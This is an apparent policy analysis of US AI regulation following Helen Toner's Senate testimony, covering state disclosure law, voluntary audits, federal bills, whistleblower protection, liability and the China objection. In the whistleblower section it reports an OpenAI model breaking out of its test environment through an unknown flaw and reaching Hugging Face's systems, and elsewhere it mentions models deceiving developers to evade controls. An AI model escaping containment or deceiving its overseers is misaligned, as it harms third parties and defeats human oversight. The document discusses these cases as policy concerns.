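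Critics of disclosure worry that lawyers will produce long documents that commit the company to very little. This is a serious risk under SB 53. Ziosi says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and must do more to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The definition of an incident leaves gaps too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* indicates that the state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. A company that cut its tests from six weeks to two would have no incident to report unless something went wrong.

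Even a dull filing gives an investigator a dated statement to compare with internal records. But a vague promise is hard to break, so this helps only if regulators insist that companies state which tests they ran, on which version of the model, and when they finished.

### The White House accord and the auditors' independence

At the federal level, commitments to audits have so far been voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump and technology executives signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that included independent audits and controls to stop models gaining unintended access to computer systems. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and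 to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. Toner's experience at OpenAI is a reason not to expect too much of these reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord includes the audits Toner asked for, but not the legal requirement or the licensing authority.

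An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose the client. Accounting has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001, and also earned large consulting fees from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for still resting on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and provide funding.

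After Enron, Congress created a board that registers and inspects the auditors of public companies, and Toner's licensing authority would do something similar for AI. Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill with a weaker remedy. According to Politico's account, relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That would rule out the crudest form of influence, but a company could still pick a more lenient evaluator next time. An authority that assigned auditors or controlled their pay would better protect auditors from company influence.

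### The three federal bills

Members of Congress have now put forward three bills that go beyond Toner's proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

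The FRONTIER Act comes closest to what Toner asked for. The original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, combined risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This revives the licensing idea in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, but applies it to models rather than companies. Both bills leave the testing to independent organisations.

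The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. In the example above, an evaluator working at the company in May would be far more likely to notice the shortened tests than an auditor who arrived in July. The bill also covers liability and would require models to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could make companies accept limits on how quickly capabilities grow, or maintain a set level of human oversight over AI that does AI research. The bill comes close to the oversight Toner hoped Congress could tighten over time, and it would require many more of the skilled officials she wanted the government to hire.

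Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But the new regulator would need some of that time to recruit evaluators and decide what they should test.

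## Whistleblower protections, liability and the objection about innovation and China

Toner wanted Congress to give employees of AI companies clear legal channels for raising concerns, because they may know long before an auditor does that a company has cut its safety tests short. Existing law protects them poorly because it mostly covers people who report illegal conduct, and much of the conduct that worried her was legal.

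In Hendrix's transcript, Toner says such an employee has to guess whether the problem is "enough of a financial issue that the SEC would cover me". The whistleblower rules of the SEC, the federal securities regulator, were not written with dangerous AI models in mind. An employee who guesses wrong can lose their job and have no remedy. Toner attributes the problem to the shortage of other rules for AI companies. Each new safety law therefore narrows this gap in protection a little, because it gives employees more violations to report.

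During recent cybersecurity tests, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Private-sector workers have protections for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations.

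### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI also gave its staff a financial reason to stay silent. When Saunders resigned, he found that the company asked every departing employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused would lose all their equity. The agreement barred signatories from criticising OpenAI or saying that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

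Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign the agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the agreements that year, his office later said. Publicity solved the problem for Kokotajlo, but an employee at a less prominent company could not count on it.

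In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, reproduced it for the senators. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
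2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies, though the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists. Because all four principles were voluntary, a company that accepted them could later abandon them, which is why Saunders and Toner both asked Congress for a law.

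### Two laws compared

A whistleblower law must specify who can claim protection, which dangers they can report, who can receive the report, and what happens if the employer retaliates. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, and California's SB 53 differ on these points.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
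| People protected | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Dangers | Violations of federal law involving AI; security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system; failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security | Specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 itself |
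| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with power to act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, and colleagues in covered roles with power to act |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | A civil action, with court orders against retaliation and legal fees |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer on a product team. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. Harris had warned the senators about such last-minute changes in California. But SB 53, unlike the federal bill, requires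 large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The federal bill is broader, but the word "specific" could make it harder to report inadequate testing. At the company that cut its tests from six weeks to two, a tester who had found a dangerous behaviour could report that managers ignored it, but one who knew only that the tests were inadequate would have a weaker case. Missing tests are a reason to fear unknown dangers, not evidence of a particular one. SB 53 may cover this situation better, because if the company's published framework had promised six weeks of tests, cutting them would break the law, and a covered employee could report that.

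Retaliation is hard to prove because employers can usually offer another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated, which she disputes. Grassley's bill borrows its rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

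An employee would first complain to the Labor Secretary and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. A fired employee could spend those months without a salary. Mitchell told the senators that a whistleblower might lose their job and be unable to pay a lawyer, and the bill awards legal costs only to those who win. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants courts to be able to order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation took place.

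The bill would only partly have solved the problem Saunders described. Under it, no contract can waive an employee's rights under the bill, so OpenAI could not have used an exit agreement to stop him from going to Congress. But the bill does not protect statements to the press or the public, or clearly forbid a company from making equity depend on public silence. AIWI proposes an explicit ban, modelled on an SEC rule, on agreements that discourage protected reports. It also proposes protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter.

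Saunders also wanted employees to have a contact in government who understood the technology and could act on a report. The bill refers to "the appropriate regulatory official" without specifying who that is. Employees would be legally protected but might still not know whom to call unless Congress also creates one of the regulators it has been debating.

Three senators who had attended Toner's hearing, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, co-sponsored the bill. It went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress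 almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), but an amendment has to be in the final text to become law.

SB 53 is in force, but Congress could still override it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would have set aside state AI laws for three years. The three leading federal bills of December 2026 would not do so.

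### Trade secrets

Companies legitimately worry that a whistleblower will reveal how their models work. Toner addressed this in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), which she gave at an April 2026 hearing on Chinese theft of American technology and adapted from her May 2025 statement to a House subcommittee. She sorts the valuable secrets into the models themselves, the methods for training them, the training data and the chip designs. The public and the government mainly need other information, such as test results, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are enough, and how far it uses AI to automate its own research. Toner found little overlap between the two lists.

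This is convincing for planned disclosures, where a company can remove sensitive details. It is less convincing for a whistleblower, who may have to explain how a system works to explain why it is dangerous. Toner herself observed that a training secret can be a single sentence. Grassley's bill limits the risk by protecting only reports made within the company or to the government, but it gives no special instructions for handling any secrets they contain.

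The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets someone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee worried about a danger that breaks no law still cannot be sure of being protected for reporting it.

Whistleblowers can also help protect secrets. Saunders said he and hundreds of colleagues could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced models, and the bill would cover a report about that kind of lapse. In her 2026 testimony, Toner asked the committee, which Grassley chaired, to pass his bill.

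### Who pays when AI causes harm

Toner's remaining measure was to clarify liability. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether existing tort and contract law was inadequate. Tort law lets people sue over injuries even if they have no contract with whoever caused them. Toner replied that it was "very unclear" how the companies along the chain from developer to user should share responsibility for unintended outcomes.

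Suppose a hospital uses a program that ranks patients by urgency, which a small company built by adapting a large developer's model. The program wrongly puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue. The developer blames the small company for adapting the model badly, the small company says the hospital ignored its instructions, and the hospital says nobody let it inspect the model. If the law does not define each one's duty to the patient, the patient faces a long lawsuit against all three, and each has less reason to prevent the error because another may end up paying.

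Toner thought software security, which people often cite as a precedent, was a poor one for AI liability. She said that she was not a tort expert, but that many tort experts did not think liability had worked well for software security. Software companies have commonly used licence terms to disclaim responsibility for flaws, leaving their customers with much of the cost. She added that AI causes different problems from ordinary software. She was attracted to liability because it is flexible, since courts can fit the incentives to the facts of each case and Congress does not have to predict every danger.

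Her written statement says the aim is for developers and deployers to take "reasonable care". This sounds like negligence, under which a victim must show that a company was careless. Courts would then need some idea of what a careful AI developer does, but Toner had told the senators that the science of managing AI risk was immature. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, avoids part of this problem but could make developers responsible for errors they could not practically prevent. Toner did not choose between the two. Neither rule works well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have.

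Federal bills introduced since then divide responsibility in different ways. In September 2025 Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. A company that deployed a system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. In the hospital example, a court would therefore look largely at what the small company did with the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information about those systems.

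Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were also debating whether to require AI companies to demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm. Such a duty could give courts the standard of care they lack.

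### Whether these measures would slow innovation

In her opening statement at the hearing, Toner said her six measures "would in no way impede further innovation". In her written statement, she made the weaker claim that targeted regulation "does not have to slow down U.S. innovation" and can support it. The written claim is easier to defend. Under questioning, she accepted that heavy-handed rules can do real damage.

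Toner's best example was credit cards. She recalled, though she was unsure of the date, that a rule change had made banks pay for fraudulent charges and that they responded by inventing better security. The transcript attributes this example to Toner, although Princeton CITP credits Harris. In 1970, Congress did limit cardholders' losses, to $50 in most cases. The logic is sound, because a bank that has to cover the losses has a reason to reduce them and is better able to do so than its customers.

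But this example concerns liability, so it offers little evidence about audits or disclosure. It also involves frequent losses that banks can count, so they can see whether a new security measure pays for itself. An AI developer can learn this way from common errors, but not from a catastrophe that has never happened.

Toner also compared AI with food safety. She said Americans barely think about whether their food is safe because the standards are so good, and that AI is very far from that point. Blumenthal added that a food company with a listeria outbreak has to recall products and loses its reputation, and that an AI disaster might hurt other companies too. Saunders made the same argument about nuclear power after Chernobyl. These examples support the claim that safety rules can protect a whole industry's market, but they do not show that the rules produce new inventions. Food inspectors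 also have reliable tests for listeria, while AI inspectors have no comparable test for many of the dangers Toner feared.

Toner argued that rules making AI more trustworthy would help pay for innovation, because consumers who distrust AI use it less, leaving companies with less revenue to spend on research. She cited surveys in which people said they were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI. Surveys are weak evidence of what people will do, however, and Toner told the same hearing that AI already affected hundreds of millions of lives. Distrust had evidently not kept companies from finding users or investors. Her argument is stronger for hospitals and banks, where one serious error can end a contract.

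Mitchell offered an example that fits AI research better. Researchers once thought it impossible to guarantee privacy mathematically, she said, but found ways to do it once privacy became a goal. She thought governments should set goals like this and be wary of dictating methods. A ban on inferring people's gender, for instance, could stop a developer from checking whether its model discriminates against women.

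Some of Toner's proposals would burden AI companies more than others. Federal research and faster government hiring would not delay any company, and whistleblower protection would be a small burden unless a company retaliated. Audits and liability would delay some launches if they worked as Toner intended. She complained that launch dates determine how much safety work gets done, and passed on pleas from employees to "help us slow down". She could fairly argue that postponing an unsafe product is not the same as holding back innovation, but the delay would still affect a company racing its rivals.

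### The China objection

Opponents of regulation often say that it would let China take the lead in AI. Toner, who had studied the Chinese industry, told Hawley that this had become an "all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She countered that China was regulating its own AI companies heavily, that its economy faced serious difficulties, and that American export controls had limited its access to advanced chips. In her written statement, she concluded that China was "far from being poised to overtake the United States".

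In testimony in April 2026, Toner still described access to the most advanced chips as a major competitive advantage for leading American companies. She also noted that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, runs most of the factories that can make them.

Chinese companies have nevertheless done better than her 2024 testimony might have led the senators to expect, and by 2026 her emphasis had changed. She told the Senate that Chinese companies were close behind American ones and that their scientists were "genuinely innovative". She also described outright theft, such as the case of Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential information from Google while working there, much of it about its AI chips.

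Much of her 2026 testimony concerned distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic had reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. Toner thought distillation had helped them but was probably not the main reason they kept up, and she warned against basing policy on the idea that Chinese progress came only from theft.

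Her point about Chinese regulation is harder to assess. Chinese AI companies have stayed close to American ones despite strict rules, which counts against the view that any regulation would ruin the industry. But many of those rules restrict what chatbots can say about politics, so they are little help in estimating how much safety tests or liability would burden American companies.

Toner's reply to the objection rested only partly on China being behind. She also told Hawley that if a rule does not slow innovation, its effect on the race is "irrelevant". This is a good answer for whistleblower protection and most disclosure, even if China catches up. It would be a weaker defence of a law requiring companies to wait for approval before each release, because a few months could matter when the lead is small. Even then, the harm from waiting would have to be weighed against the danger of theft.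 Saunders pointed out that an American lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the models. Rules that improve security would help to preserve that lead.

Rachel Leach's 2026 study of the subcommittee's six AI hearings criticises how they framed innovation and national rivalry. The criticism partly applies to Toner. She challenged the use of China as an excuse and asked who gets to decide how companies develop AI. But she defended her measures largely by promising that they would not slow American companies down, and she did not ask the senators to consider whether to develop some kinds of AI more slowly, or not at all. Mitchell came closer when she questioned the pursuit of AGI itself. Toner's approach was sensible because she was trying to win votes from senators who cared about the race. But a senator persuaded in this way has little reason to support a safety rule that does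 slow companies down.
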